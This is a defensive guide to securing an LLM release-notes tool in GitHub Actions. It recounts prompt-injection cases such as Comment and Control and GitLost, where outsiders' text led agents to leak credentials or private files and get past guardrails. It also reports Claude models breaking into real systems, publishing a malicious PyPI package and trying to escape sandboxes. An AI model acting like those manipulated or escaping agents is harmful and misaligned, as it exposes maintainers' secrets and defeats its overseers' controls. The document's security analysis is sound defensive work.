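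Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack achieves nothing because the outcome in each scenario never changes. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 seem to show a similar effect. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 95% after 15 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

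The formula may instead badly underestimate the risk from adaptive attackers. They learn from each failure, so p rises as they go, and the hundredth attempt depends on the previous 99. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this process with teams of AI agents that search for a working injection, post notes for one another and look at the best attempts so far. Successful approaches can be stored for later searches. People do the same thing more slowly. In the public competition, the success rates against several models climbed between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a reusable strategy. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

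The maintainers cannot limit n by watching for suspicious pull requests either. In a public repository, the workflow file often contains the prompt and the model's name. An attacker can use these to build a copy of the tool and practise in private, so the first attempt the maintainers see may already work.

### Whether resistance should count

There is a reasonable case for giving the model some credit. Every other check in the pipeline can also fail, including human review, and teams still use reviewers. Most attackers look for easy targets. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A maintainer who uses one of these models for a narrow task may never see a successful injection.

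Wiz instead starts from the worst case. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the design of the whole system, because the attacks that broke the most robust model worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The disagreement is partly about which attacker to plan for. A low attack success rate describes only the attackers in that test, and attackers are improving along with the models. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became significantly less resistant when they gave the attacking agents a more capable model. They had switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, so the complete products may resist attacks better. Still, a maintainer who approves a tool today can't know which models attackers will have next year.

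The same experiment closely resembles the library's situation. Many tests check whether a model can be made to do something obviously harmful, such as leaking a password. A model may refuse because the action is harmful, even if it has treated the injected text as a legitimate instruction. Kurakin and colleagues instead used harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and their attackers reliably got models to perform them, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Proposing 2.4.2 instead of 3.0.0 looks just as harmless, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

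Resistance to prompt injection is therefore a good reason to prefer one model over another, and it should make incidents rarer. But even a 0.4% failure rate on someone else's test should not persuade the maintainers to give the tool a permission they would not give a stranger.

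## Limiting the tool's tokens, secrets and reading rights

A stranger can read the library's public repository but can't change it. The token that GitHub creates for each job may allow much more, and a manipulated tool can use any token or secret the job holds. The token's limits are more reliable than the model's training because GitHub enforces them whatever the model does.

### Setting the job's token

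The first step is to check the default token permissions, which are under "Workflow permissions" in the Actions settings of the repository or organisation. GitHub originally gave nearly every job a token that could read and write to the repository. It later made read-only the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023), and it has reported that many workflows still run with full write access they don't need. With a read-only default, a tool that someone adds without much thought can't push code or edit a release. Switching to read-only may break older jobs that rely on write access, and the maintainers then have to list the permissions those jobs need.

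The `permissions` key, which GitHub (2021) introduced, limits a workflow token's permissions for the whole workflow or for a single job. Any permission missing from the list becomes "none". It is safest to give the workflow an empty list and each job a short one, so that a new job starts with no permissions.

A job is the smallest unit to which GitHub can assign token permissions. According to its documentation, every action and command that uses the token within a job gets the rights listed for that job. If one step calls the model and another in the same job saves a release, both have write access. Leaving the token out of a step's settings doesn't help, because an action can fetch it anyway, according to GitHub's hardening guide. The maintainers therefore have to put the two steps in separate jobs.

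Write permissions also allow more than their names suggest. A job needs `contents: write` to save a draft release, but that permission also lets it push code and may let it start a release. GitHub normally doesn't start new runs in response to changes made with the job's token, which prevents endless loops, but it makes an exception for two events that start a workflow on request. If the release pipeline accepts such requests, a job whose token has the right write permission can start it.

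The token expires when the job ends, so a time limit on the job, such as ten minutes, is an easy way to shorten the token's lifetime. This matters most on a project's own machines, where GitHub can keep renewing the token for up to 24 hours. A time limit won't stop an attacker who uses the token immediately, but it prevents a manipulated agent from keeping the token valid by holding the job open.

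The token is automatically limited to one repository. Under GitHub's bug bounty rules, it should not reach private content in other repositories, so GitHub treats this limit as a security boundary. Maintainers usually lose the limit by adding another credential so that a tool can read a second repository. For this, GitHub recommends a deploy key, which works for a single repository, or failing that, an app installed only on the repositories concerned. It warns against ever using a classic personal access token, which gives access to all of its owner's repositories and all those the owner can reach in their organisations.

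Most jobs begin with GitHub's checkout action, which downloads the repository to the runner and by default stores a copy of the token on disk for later Git commands. *Unsafe Checkout*, from actsense, warns that any later step can read this copy. Version 6 of the action moved it from the repository's Git configuration to a separate temporary file, according to a copy of the action's documentation hosted by PSI, a Swiss research institute. The token is now harder to publish by accident with the repository's files, but a tool on the same runner can still open the temporary file. Setting `persist-credentials: false` removes the stored copy. A tool that can only read files then has one less place to find the token, though a tool that runs commands may find it elsewhere.

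Since June 2026 the checkout action has also refused by default to fetch code from outsiders' forks in the riskiest kinds of run, according to GitHub. This helps keep outsiders' code away from the job's credentials, but the tool can still read text they write.

The token's default permissions are set in the repository's or organisation's settings, but the `permissions` lists are in workflow files. GitHub points out that anyone with write access can raise the token's permissions by editing one of these files, so a one-word change from `read` to `write` deserves careful review.

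### Credentials missing from the permissions list

The `permissions` list covers only the job's token. A job with an empty list can still hold a signing key, a cloud login and the key to the model service. It may also be able to write to the shared cache.

Stored secrets are the most visible of these because the workflow file has to name them. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets applied to a whole repository or organisation and were difficult to use safely. It announced that maintainers would be able to tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow, so that a modified workflow would not receive it. Maintainers can already put a secret in a protected environment, where a job cannot read it until a reviewer approves the job.

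Once a secret is on the runner, giving it to a step other than the tool's offers little protection. Other processes may be able to read it from an environment variable, and if the workflow inserts it into a command, GitHub stores the finished script, including the secret, on disk. *Under the hood* adds that an agent with a shell can search configuration files, logs and the operating system's records of running processes. GitHub removes secrets from memory if the workflow doesn't refer to them, so the maintainers can protect the signing key by keeping it out of the tool's workflow.

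Other credentials don't appear in the workflow file, which shows only the step that logs in. Wiz found that common login steps write them to disk as ordinary files. The login actions for Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure leave cloud credentials. Docker's leaves a password or token for a package registry, a credential that may permit more than its name suggests. Even the checkout action leaves a private key if the maintainers have given it a deploy key.

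Wiz tested this on a workflow that sorted issues with Google's Gemini model. The workflow accessed Gemini through Google Cloud, so a login step left a credentials file on the runner. An outsider's issue led the model to print the file's contents in the workflow log. According to Wiz, these actions' default models were very cautious with GitHub's stored secrets but didn't treat such files as sensitive.

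Newer models may well recognise secrets, but not always in time to protect them. In another of Wiz's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify the secrets in a file only after reading it. The workflow had detailed logging turned on, so the log recorded the file's contents before the model could decide to protect them. Wiz advises against detailed logs in public repositories and against combining login steps with a broadly capable AI action in the same workflow.

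### Keeping the model service's key away from the tool

Every LLM tool must identify itself to the model service. If an attacker steals a long-lived key, the project pays for the attacker's usage until someone revokes the key.

A plain model call carries a small risk, because the maintainers' own code holds the key and the model never receives it. But an agent that runs commands on the same machine as its key can look for the key.

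Maintainers can replace the long-lived key with the job's token. Since July 2026, GitHub (2026) has allowed this for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, which previously needed a stored personal access token. A stolen job token works only until the job ends. But when the organisation pays directly, budgets for individual users don't apply, so the maintainers should set a spending limit for each session.

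GitHub's documentation includes an example job in which Copilot summarises a commit, a task very close to drafting release notes. The job has two permissions, `contents: read` and `copilot-requests: write`. Despite its name, the second only lets the job send requests to the model. GitHub warns on the same page that running the agent directly in a workflow step gives it broad access to the job's environment, and recommends GitHub Agentic Workflows for most automation.

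That system keeps the key in a proxy, a separate program. The agent runs in its own container and sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key, forwards each request to the model service and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can read every file and variable in its container without finding the key. A second program, called a gateway, does the same for the credentials of other services the agent uses.

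The attacker can still send requests through the proxy while the job runs, so the maintainers need a spending limit. The design also assumes that the agent can't break out of its container. The proxy protects only the credentials that someone has moved behind it. According to *Under the hood*, the agent has read-only access to the runner's file system, except for selected directories that are hidden. A login step that saves its credentials outside those directories would leave them readable to the agent.

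### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack that Guan called Comment and Control. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attack.

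All three agents read text that outsiders could write, such as pull-request titles and comments. They could also run commands on a machine that held credentials, and could post their results on GitHub. An outsider's text could therefore lead an agent to collect a credential and publish it in a comment, a log entry or, in Anthropic's case, a security finding. Two of the agents started automatically when the text arrived, but Copilot started only after a maintainer assigned it the issue.

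While its agent ran, GitHub also filtered the environment, scanned for secrets and restricted network access, but Guan's team got past all three protections. A firewall offers limited protection against this kind of leak because the agent needs access to GitHub for its normal work, and the credential can be sent out through that same connection.

All three companies confirmed the findings, but their responses were modest:

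| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | Classified it as a known architectural limitation |

None of them published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people using older versions may not have known they were at risk.

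Guan objected that Google's agent kept the same capabilities and that Anthropic should have given its reviewer only the tools a security review needs. Guan expected a reworded attack to work against Anthropic's agent, but did not fully test this after the fix. The objection is sound even without such a test, because both fixes make particular attacks harder but leave the credential on the machine that processes a stranger's text. GitHub's answer is the most useful to someone choosing a tool, because it implies that GitHub does not treat those protections as a security boundary.

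### GitLost and the risk of read-only access

The agents in Comment and Control could run commands and held valuable credentials, but a tool can do serious harm with much less access. In *GitLost* (2026), Levi of the security company Noma demonstrated a leak from a workflow that only read repositories and posted comments.

The workflow used GitHub Agentic Workflows and started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository, worded like an ordinary request from a colleague, and an automated process assigned it. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents publicly. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

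The harm came from the agent reading a private file and then posting a comment, both of which its permissions allowed. It did not change any code or steal a credential. The separation of reading from writing in GitHub Agentic Workflows doesn't necessarily prevent this. A later stage checks the agent's comment for things like secrets and unwanted links before posting it, but an ordinary paragraph from a private file contains neither and could pass.

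In fairness to GitHub's design, a job's own token can't read private content in other repositories, so someone must have given the workflow a broader credential. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) accordingly calls the workflow misconfigured. GitLost shows that once the workflow had that credential, only the model's guardrails protected the private repositories, though it doesn't show that every such workflow can leak private code.

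GitHub did not reply to The Register's questions, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had suggested a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added when the article appeared. In March, GitHub had already announced plans for controls that would take into account whether a repository is public or private. When Agentic Workflows became generally available in November, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) noted that its protections did not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a team grants directly.

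BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) describes a similar leak through an integration that connects a developer's own AI assistant to GitHub. Invariant Labs found that leak more than a year before GitLost. The advice was to give the assistant access only to the repositories it needs, which would also have prevented GitLost.

### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

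Both attacks needed an agent that could reach private data, read untrusted text, and send information to the attacker. Security engineers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the usual rule is that no tool should have all three at once. If any one is missing, an outsider can't use the tool to steal data, because there is no private data to take, no way to give the tool instructions, or no way to get the data out.

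Credentials and reports of unfixed flaws count as private data, so giving a job read access to everything can be unwise even in a public repository. For instance, `security-events: read` lets a job read warnings from GitHub's code scanner that the public can't see.

Outward channels are harder to list. They include comments and web requests, but also public logs, release notes and even version numbers. A choice between three version numbers conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so an attacker would need at least 81 releases to extract a 128-bit key this way, which would take almost seven years if a library releases monthly. A single paragraph of release notes could contain the whole key. Limiting the form of an answer can therefore make a channel too slow to be useful, even if it doesn't close the channel completely.

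The rule applies to the pipeline as a whole. Suppose one job reads private data and a stranger's pull request but can't post anything, and a second job publishes the first job's draft. Neither job meets all three conditions, but the draft can still expose a secret to the public. The same can happen over several days if one run saves a file that a later run reads. Maintainers who split a tool into jobs need to follow the text from one job to the next.

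The rule also covers only data theft. A tool with no private data can still push harmful code, if it has write access, or propose version 2.4.2 for a breaking change. Some useful tools, such as an assistant that answers customers' questions from internal documents, need all three conditions. A company that wants such a tool has to make the outward channel safe, for instance by having a person read each answer before it goes out.

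### Permissions for the release-notes tool

The library's maintainers can build their tool as a plain model call and divide the work into three jobs:

| Job | Token permissions | Other credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the merged pull requests | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: read` | None |
| Send the text to the model | None | The model service's key |
| Save the draft release | `contents: write` | None |

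If the tool uses Copilot, the second job can have the `copilot-requests: write` permission instead of a stored key. The first and third jobs run only the maintainers' ordinary code. Only the third job can change the repository. It never contacts the model, but it still has to treat the draft as text and never as a command. If a maintainer pastes the draft into GitHub by hand, the project can drop the third job and its write permission.

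An agent would need `contents: read` and `pull-requests: read` in the same job that contacts the model, with the service's key kept behind a proxy. It should not have `contents: write`, even if that would let it save its own draft. On a public project, leaving out `issues: read` restricts the agent less than it seems to, because an agent with internet access can read the issues on the web.

In every version, the tool reads untrusted text and its output becomes public, so two of the three conditions are unavoidable. The maintainers therefore have to keep private data away from it, which is easy while it reads only one public repository. If they later want the notes to mention changes in a private companion project, they should write those lines themselves, because a credential for the private repository would give the tool access to private data and so meet the third condition.

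## Confining the tool's commands and network access

Even without credentials, a tool that can run commands and open connections can alter files on its runner or attack other computers. The simplest protection is not to give it those abilities.

### Whether the tool needs a shell

A plain model call gives the model no shell, file access or web access, so the maintainers don't need to sandbox it. Their own code opens one connection, to the model service.

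An agent is useful when the material is too large for a prompt. For instance, the library's tool may have to search hundreds of files to check whether a "clean-up" really removes a public function. This requires permission to read and search files, but not to change them, run programs or browse the web. Anthropic's *Security* page for the Claude Code action recommends allowing only the tools a task needs when people without write access can start the agent. Its example is an agent that can only view issues.

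Agents often need the network only to download things that an ordinary step could fetch beforehand. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises maintainers to install dependencies before Codex starts, because the recommended settings give Codex no network access. If an earlier job collects the library's pull requests, the agent needs only that collection, the code and a connection to the model service.

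### What each kind of isolation separates

Some agents have to run programs, for example to see whether a change breaks the tests. Maintainers can confine these agents in several ways, usually in combination.

| Control | What it separates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A program, and any programs it starts, from forbidden files and addresses | The kernel, and often most readable files |
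| Container | A group of programs with its own files, process list and network | The kernel and the software that runs containers |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The physical machine and the hypervisor that divides it |
| Outbound allowlist | The tool from every address not on the list | Each allowed service, with everyone else who uses it |

A GitHub-hosted runner is already a virtual machine, which protects GitHub and its other customers from the job. Keeping the tool away from the job's secrets requires further isolation inside the runner.

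File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, an agent with open network access can send out any sensitive file it can read, and one that can write anywhere can alter the system to regain network access. Access to the software that manages containers is just as dangerous, because it amounts to control of the whole machine.

A sandbox may also restrict only some of what an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory but can read almost the entire computer. The profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions* likewise govern local commands but not connected apps or MCP servers, which are programs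 that give an agent extra tools. Maintainers therefore have to check the limits on each tool the agent can use.

### The layers of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes in detail how to separate an agent from the rest of its runner. It assumes that an attacker may take over the agent's container and run any code in it, so the other layers have to contain the damage.

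The outermost layer is the runner's virtual machine. Inside it, the agent has its own container, and three trusted containers handle its connections: a firewall, the proxy that holds the model service's key, and the gateway to the MCP servers. The design also relies on the kernel and the software that runs the containers. If an attacker finds a serious flaw in any of these, the protections built on top may fail.

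The firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a filter that allows only listed domains. The setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it launches the agent, so the agent can't inherit it. In strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects workflows that use wildcard domains or give the agent write permissions. But maintainers can still allow a group of domains with a single word, such as `python` or `node`. Each group includes public package sites, which the library's tool doesn't need for drafting notes.

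The model proxy keeps the key away from the agent. But GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so if the agent runs a stranger's test, the test may also be able to send requests through the proxy. The gateway starts each MCP server in its own container, and maintainers can restrict which operations a server offers, for instance by letting the agent read issues but not delete a repository.

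The file system was harder to lock down because coding agents expect to find compilers and other programs on the machine, and many fail in a bare container. GitHub's solution is the read-only view of the runner's files, but its documentation also describes a permissive mode that adds write access to the runner's home and temporary directories. Home directories often contain login files and settings that other programs load when they start. Maintainers who use this mode should check what earlier steps have left there and should not run anything important later in the same job.

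The last layer is logging. The firewall records which addresses the agent contacted, the proxy records its requests to the model, and the gateway records its use of tools. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. These logs help maintainers work out how far an attack got, but don't stop it. GitHub excludes covert channels from its threat model, so the design isn't guaranteed to stop an agent from signalling through, say, the timing of permitted requests.

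The agent can't change the repository directly. It can only propose changes, which a later job checks before making them.

### The options in OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions

Many projects use an AI company's own action instead. OpenAI's has a `permission-profile` setting for the files and addresses that Codex's commands can reach, and a `safety-strategy` setting for the rights Codex has on the runner. The second setting has four options:

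| Option | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `drop-sudo` (default) | Removes administrator rights before Codex starts | Can permanently alter a machine that the project reuses |
| `unprivileged-user` | Runs Codex under a separate, weaker account | Maintainers must create the account and set its file access |
| `read-only` | Prevents file changes and direct network access | Leaves administrator rights in place |
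| `unsafe` | Removes no rights | Is the only option on Windows runners |

The name `read-only` is misleading because the setting doesn't protect the API key by itself. On GitHub's runners, the default account can gain administrator rights without a password and then read the memory of other programs, including the one that holds the key. OpenAI's *Security* says this often surprises developers, who expect read-only access without a network to be enough. On Linux, the default option now also cuts Codex off from the software that manages containers.

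If a workflow lets people without write access start the agent, Anthropic's action tries to remove Anthropic, cloud and GitHub secrets from the environment of any command that Claude runs. On suitable Linux runners, it also isolates those commands from other processes. Anthropic calls the removal "best-effort" and says that it reduces the risk of prompt injection without eliminating it. The library's tool starts when a maintainer merges a pull request, so its workflow has no reason to let anyone else start it. The tool would apparently read a stranger's pull request description without this protection unless the maintainers turned it on themselves.

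The two companies' agents also behave differently when a sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox, and in an automated job probably nobody will read the warning. The sandbox can easily fail to start on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default security policy blocks a component it needs. Maintainers can make the job fail instead by setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true. They should also set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, because otherwise Claude can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux and Windows it rejects policies that the platform doesn't support. On GitHub's runners, OpenAI's action removes the Ubuntu restriction that blocks the sandbox.

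OpenAI recommends making Codex the last step in its job and passing its output to a new job, because an agent with loose permissions may leave programs running after it exits or alter the code of actions that later steps use.

### Protection that starts too late

A sandbox can't stop anything that happens before it starts. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a flaw that let an outsider run code on the runner before the sandbox was in place. The attacker needed no privileges and no help from a user. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0, in the CVE Program's public record of CVE-2026-12537, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026).

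When a person used Gemini CLI interactively, it loaded settings from a folder only after the person had chosen to trust that folder. In automated runs, it loaded them without asking for approval. In a job that reviews pull requests, the folder contains the contributor's files, so a stranger could supply settings that took effect before the sandbox did. The attack didn't depend on fooling the model, so using a model that was harder to fool would not have prevented it.

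Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes a second flaw. Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands in the mode that approves the agent's actions automatically. Even if a workflow's settings file allowed only one harmless command, the agent could run any shell command.

Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws in April 2026, but workflows that specify an older version don't get the fix. The new version broke some pipelines that relied on automatic trust. Their maintainers can restore automatic trust by setting one variable, though Google tells those whose workflows process untrusted text to harden them first. A maintainer who sets the variable just to get a failing job working may restore the original weakness.

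Other agents' settings need the same protection as their instruction files. Anthropic's action restores the project's configuration from the base branch, but the lower-level `claude-code-base-action` doesn't. OpenAI warns that Codex's configuration must not come from an untrusted checkout.

### An approved address that carries data out

An allowlist limits where an agent can connect, but an attacker may control part of an approved site. Claude Code's web-fetching tool used to approve every page on huggingface.co, where people share AI models, without asking the user. Anyone can publish there, so this approval included any pages an attacker had created.

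According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*, an attacker who got text into a Claude Code session could direct the agent to request the attacker's files on that site. The requests could send out any files or environment variables the agent could read. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity of 6.0 and lists 2.1.163 as the first version without it. A release tool may be more exposed than the score reflects, because the attack requires getting text into the session and a release tool reads strangers' text on every run.

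Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands would not have stopped these requests, because the web-fetching tool runs outside it. Anthropic warns of the same problem when the sandbox's allowlist includes a broad domain such as github.com, which is the route Comment and Control used.

The sandbox's built-in filter also relies on the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach an address that isn't on the list. Maintainers who need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they must then maintain the proxy and protect all the data that passes through it. The library's maintainers can largely avoid the problem by allowing only the model service.

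### An open connection that nobody noticed

A sandbox cannot keep a tool off the internet if someone leaves its network access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had been asked to retrieve hidden information from fictional targets, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

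In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January but which it found only in August. In the case that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

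Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. The tests were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

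Models also sometimes try to get out of their sandbox during ordinary coding work, with no attacker involved. Anthropic simulated software engineering, data engineering and operations tasks that a model could not complete inside its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. The newer Opus 5 tried in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, but a pipeline that still uses an older model doesn't benefit from this improvement.

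Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it, and the maintainers' settings may not work as they expect. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests allow a connection only to the model service by default. They also keep the keys outside the environment and require testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

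The library's maintainers can easily adopt that last rule. Before the agent starts, an ordinary step in the same sandbox can try to reach an address that should be blocked and to write to a file that should be protected. If either attempt succeeds, the job should stop. This check covers only the routes it tries, but it would detect a completely open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests.

Monitoring can add another layer of protection, depending on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

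### Harmful content through a permitted channel

Even a sandbox that works perfectly has to let the tool's answer out, and it can't check whether that answer is true or safe. The GitLost leak, which exposed a private file through a public comment, didn't require escaping a sandbox. A fully confined agent can also describe a breaking change as a clean-up and propose a patch release, version 2.4.2.

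More detailed controls have the same limit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that adds the credential after confirming that an agent is pushing only to its assigned branch. This protects the other branches but doesn't establish that the code is harmless.

Files the agent is allowed to write can also do harm later. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may run an altered script or build step outside the sandbox. If the library's agent can write to its working directory and the pipeline then builds the package from that directory, the agent can change the package without breaking any rule. The maintainers should therefore keep only the draft and the proposed version number from the agent's job and build the package from a fresh copy of the source.

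## Checking the tool's output before anything uses it

Even if the library's maintainers keep only the draft and the proposed version number from the tool's answer, the next step still has to use them. The script that runs that step may have credentials, a shell and network access, even if the tool has none of these. An attacker who controls the answer can then do harm through the maintainers' own code.

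The model produces only text, so the harm depends on how the script uses that text. If the script puts it into a shell command, part of it may run as a command. If the script uses it as a file name, the script may overwrite a file outside the intended folder. A label can start another workflow, and a version number affects which programs install the release automatically.

### How often workflows trust a model's answer

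Wang and colleagues measured how common this mistake is in a May 2026 study. They built TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them, and applied it to 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 workflows as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable. In 419 of the 496, an outsider could influence a later step through the tool's output. In 103, an outsider's text could reach an agent able to act on it directly. Both flaws were present in 26 workflows.

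Most of the 496 vulnerable workflows (393) used GitHub's plain model-call action, which is not an agent. About half of the 795 workflows found using this action were vulnerable, compared with 13 of the 5,212 that used Anthropic's Claude Code action. Part of the difference comes from the Claude Code action's built-in access check, which the plain action lacks. Still, a plain model call limits only what the tool can do by itself, not what the rest of the workflow can do with its answer.

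TaintAWI uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through a program. It starts with text such as issue titles, pull-request descriptions, comments and branch names, and traces it through variables, files and the values that steps and jobs pass to one another. When tainted text enters a model's prompt, TaintAWI marks all of the model's output as tainted too, because an attacker may have influenced it even if it repeats none of the attacker's words. It then checks whether tainted output reaches a step that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue.

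Finally, it discards any path that an outsider could not start, which reduced the number of suspect workflows from 881 to 519. Of the 362 workflows removed, 335 relied on access checks built into the action, and only 56 had a check added by the workflow's author (some had both).

TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases when it did not mark the model's answers as tainted. Four other analysers found at most 78, and none of the cases that ran through the model's output. The comparison favours TaintAWI, since all 496 cases came from its own reports. Even so, scripts may still handle model output unsafely when an ordinary workflow scanner gives no warnings.

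The researchers called a workflow "exploitable" if, after reading it, they judged that an outsider could attack it under their assumptions. They acknowledge that some attacks may fail in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. *We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most reported attacks on AI workflows don't work, because several independent defences block them. This may well be true of many of the 496. Of the 343 cases that nobody had reported before, Wang and colleagues prioritised the 187 in repositories with at least one star or one successful run, so some of the others were probably in abandoned projects. However, maintainers had responded in 26 cases and had accepted or fixed the flaw in 24. Some of the defences also depend on the model refusing, which the worst-case assumption rules out.

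The analysis also misses some flaws. The researchers checked 400 reports that only the other analysers had made and found 13 real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI can lose track of data in complicated shell code, in separate script files and in commands that a script assembles as it runs. The study also covers only workflows that use a known AI action. If the library's maintainers call a model service from their own script, the study did not cover their kind of pipeline.

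### Flaws in two official examples

One of GitHub's starter workflows summarised new issues. A model wrote the summary, and the next step posted it as a comment by pasting it into a shell command between single quotation marks. GitHub inserts such values before the shell reads the command, so a single quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text, and the shell would treat the rest as part of the command. That step also held a token that could write to issues. Even without an attacker, an apostrophe in the summary could have broken the command.

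In late February 2026 GitHub changed the template to pass the summary through an environment variable, which the shell handles as text. Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 workflows, because projects that copy a template don't receive later fixes to it.

In Google's example workflow for its Gemini action, the model sorted a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels, which a later job applied. The job checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to an issue in the batch, so an outsider could open an issue that got an unrelated issue or pull request relabelled. A fixed list of permitted numbers would not have caught this, because those numbers differ from run to run. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant by the time the researchers reported the flaw, which Google then fixed.

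### Turning the answer into checked values

Wang and colleagues recommend typed output, an answer restricted to a fixed format or list of values. The library's tool doesn't have to write a version number at all. It can return `patch`, `minor` or `major`, and ordinary code can work out 2.4.2, 2.5.0 or 3.0.0 from the current 2.4.1. It can return the notes as a list of entries instead of one block of text:

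| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Release level | Exactly `patch`, `minor` or `major` |
| Pull request | A number from the list that the earlier job collected, used once |
| Category | Exactly `fix`, `feature` or `breaking` |
| Description | One line of 10 to 200 characters, with no links or HTML |

Many model services can force an answer into such a format, which makes malformed answers rare. The pipeline still has to do its own format check, because the maintainers assume that an attacker chooses the answer.

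The code that reads the answer should reject it if any fields are missing or unexpected, and should not search free text for a usable value. A script that looks for the word "patch" anywhere in the answer may find it in a sentence about an earlier patch. Later steps should receive the parsed values, never the original text. Otherwise two programs may read the same text differently. For example, if a field appears twice, one may use the first value and the other the second.

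The whole of each value then has to match an entry on an allowlist, a list of permitted values. It is easy to accept a partial match by mistake, as an example script in GitHub's *Threat Detection* documentation did in April 2026. The script sent an agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and approved the output if the reply contained "safe". Because "unsafe" contains "safe", the script also approved everything the model flagged.

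Limits on length and on the number of entries keep an attacker from flooding the release page or hiding an important entry among hundreds of others. The code should reject an answer that exceeds a limit rather than truncate it, because an attacker could otherwise pad the notes until the warning about a breaking change gets cut off.

Text that is harmless in one place can have a special meaning in another, so the code has to escape the tool's answer (neutralise any characters with a special meaning) for the place where it will appear. On a release page, the code has to neutralise links, images, hidden comments and the @-mentions that notify people. In a settings file, a line break can turn the rest of a description into a separate setting. A shell command is the most dangerous destination, and the maintainers should never paste an answer into one, even after escaping it. They can pass it through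 a file or a quoted environment variable instead. The simplest way to protect a file name is to have the code choose it.

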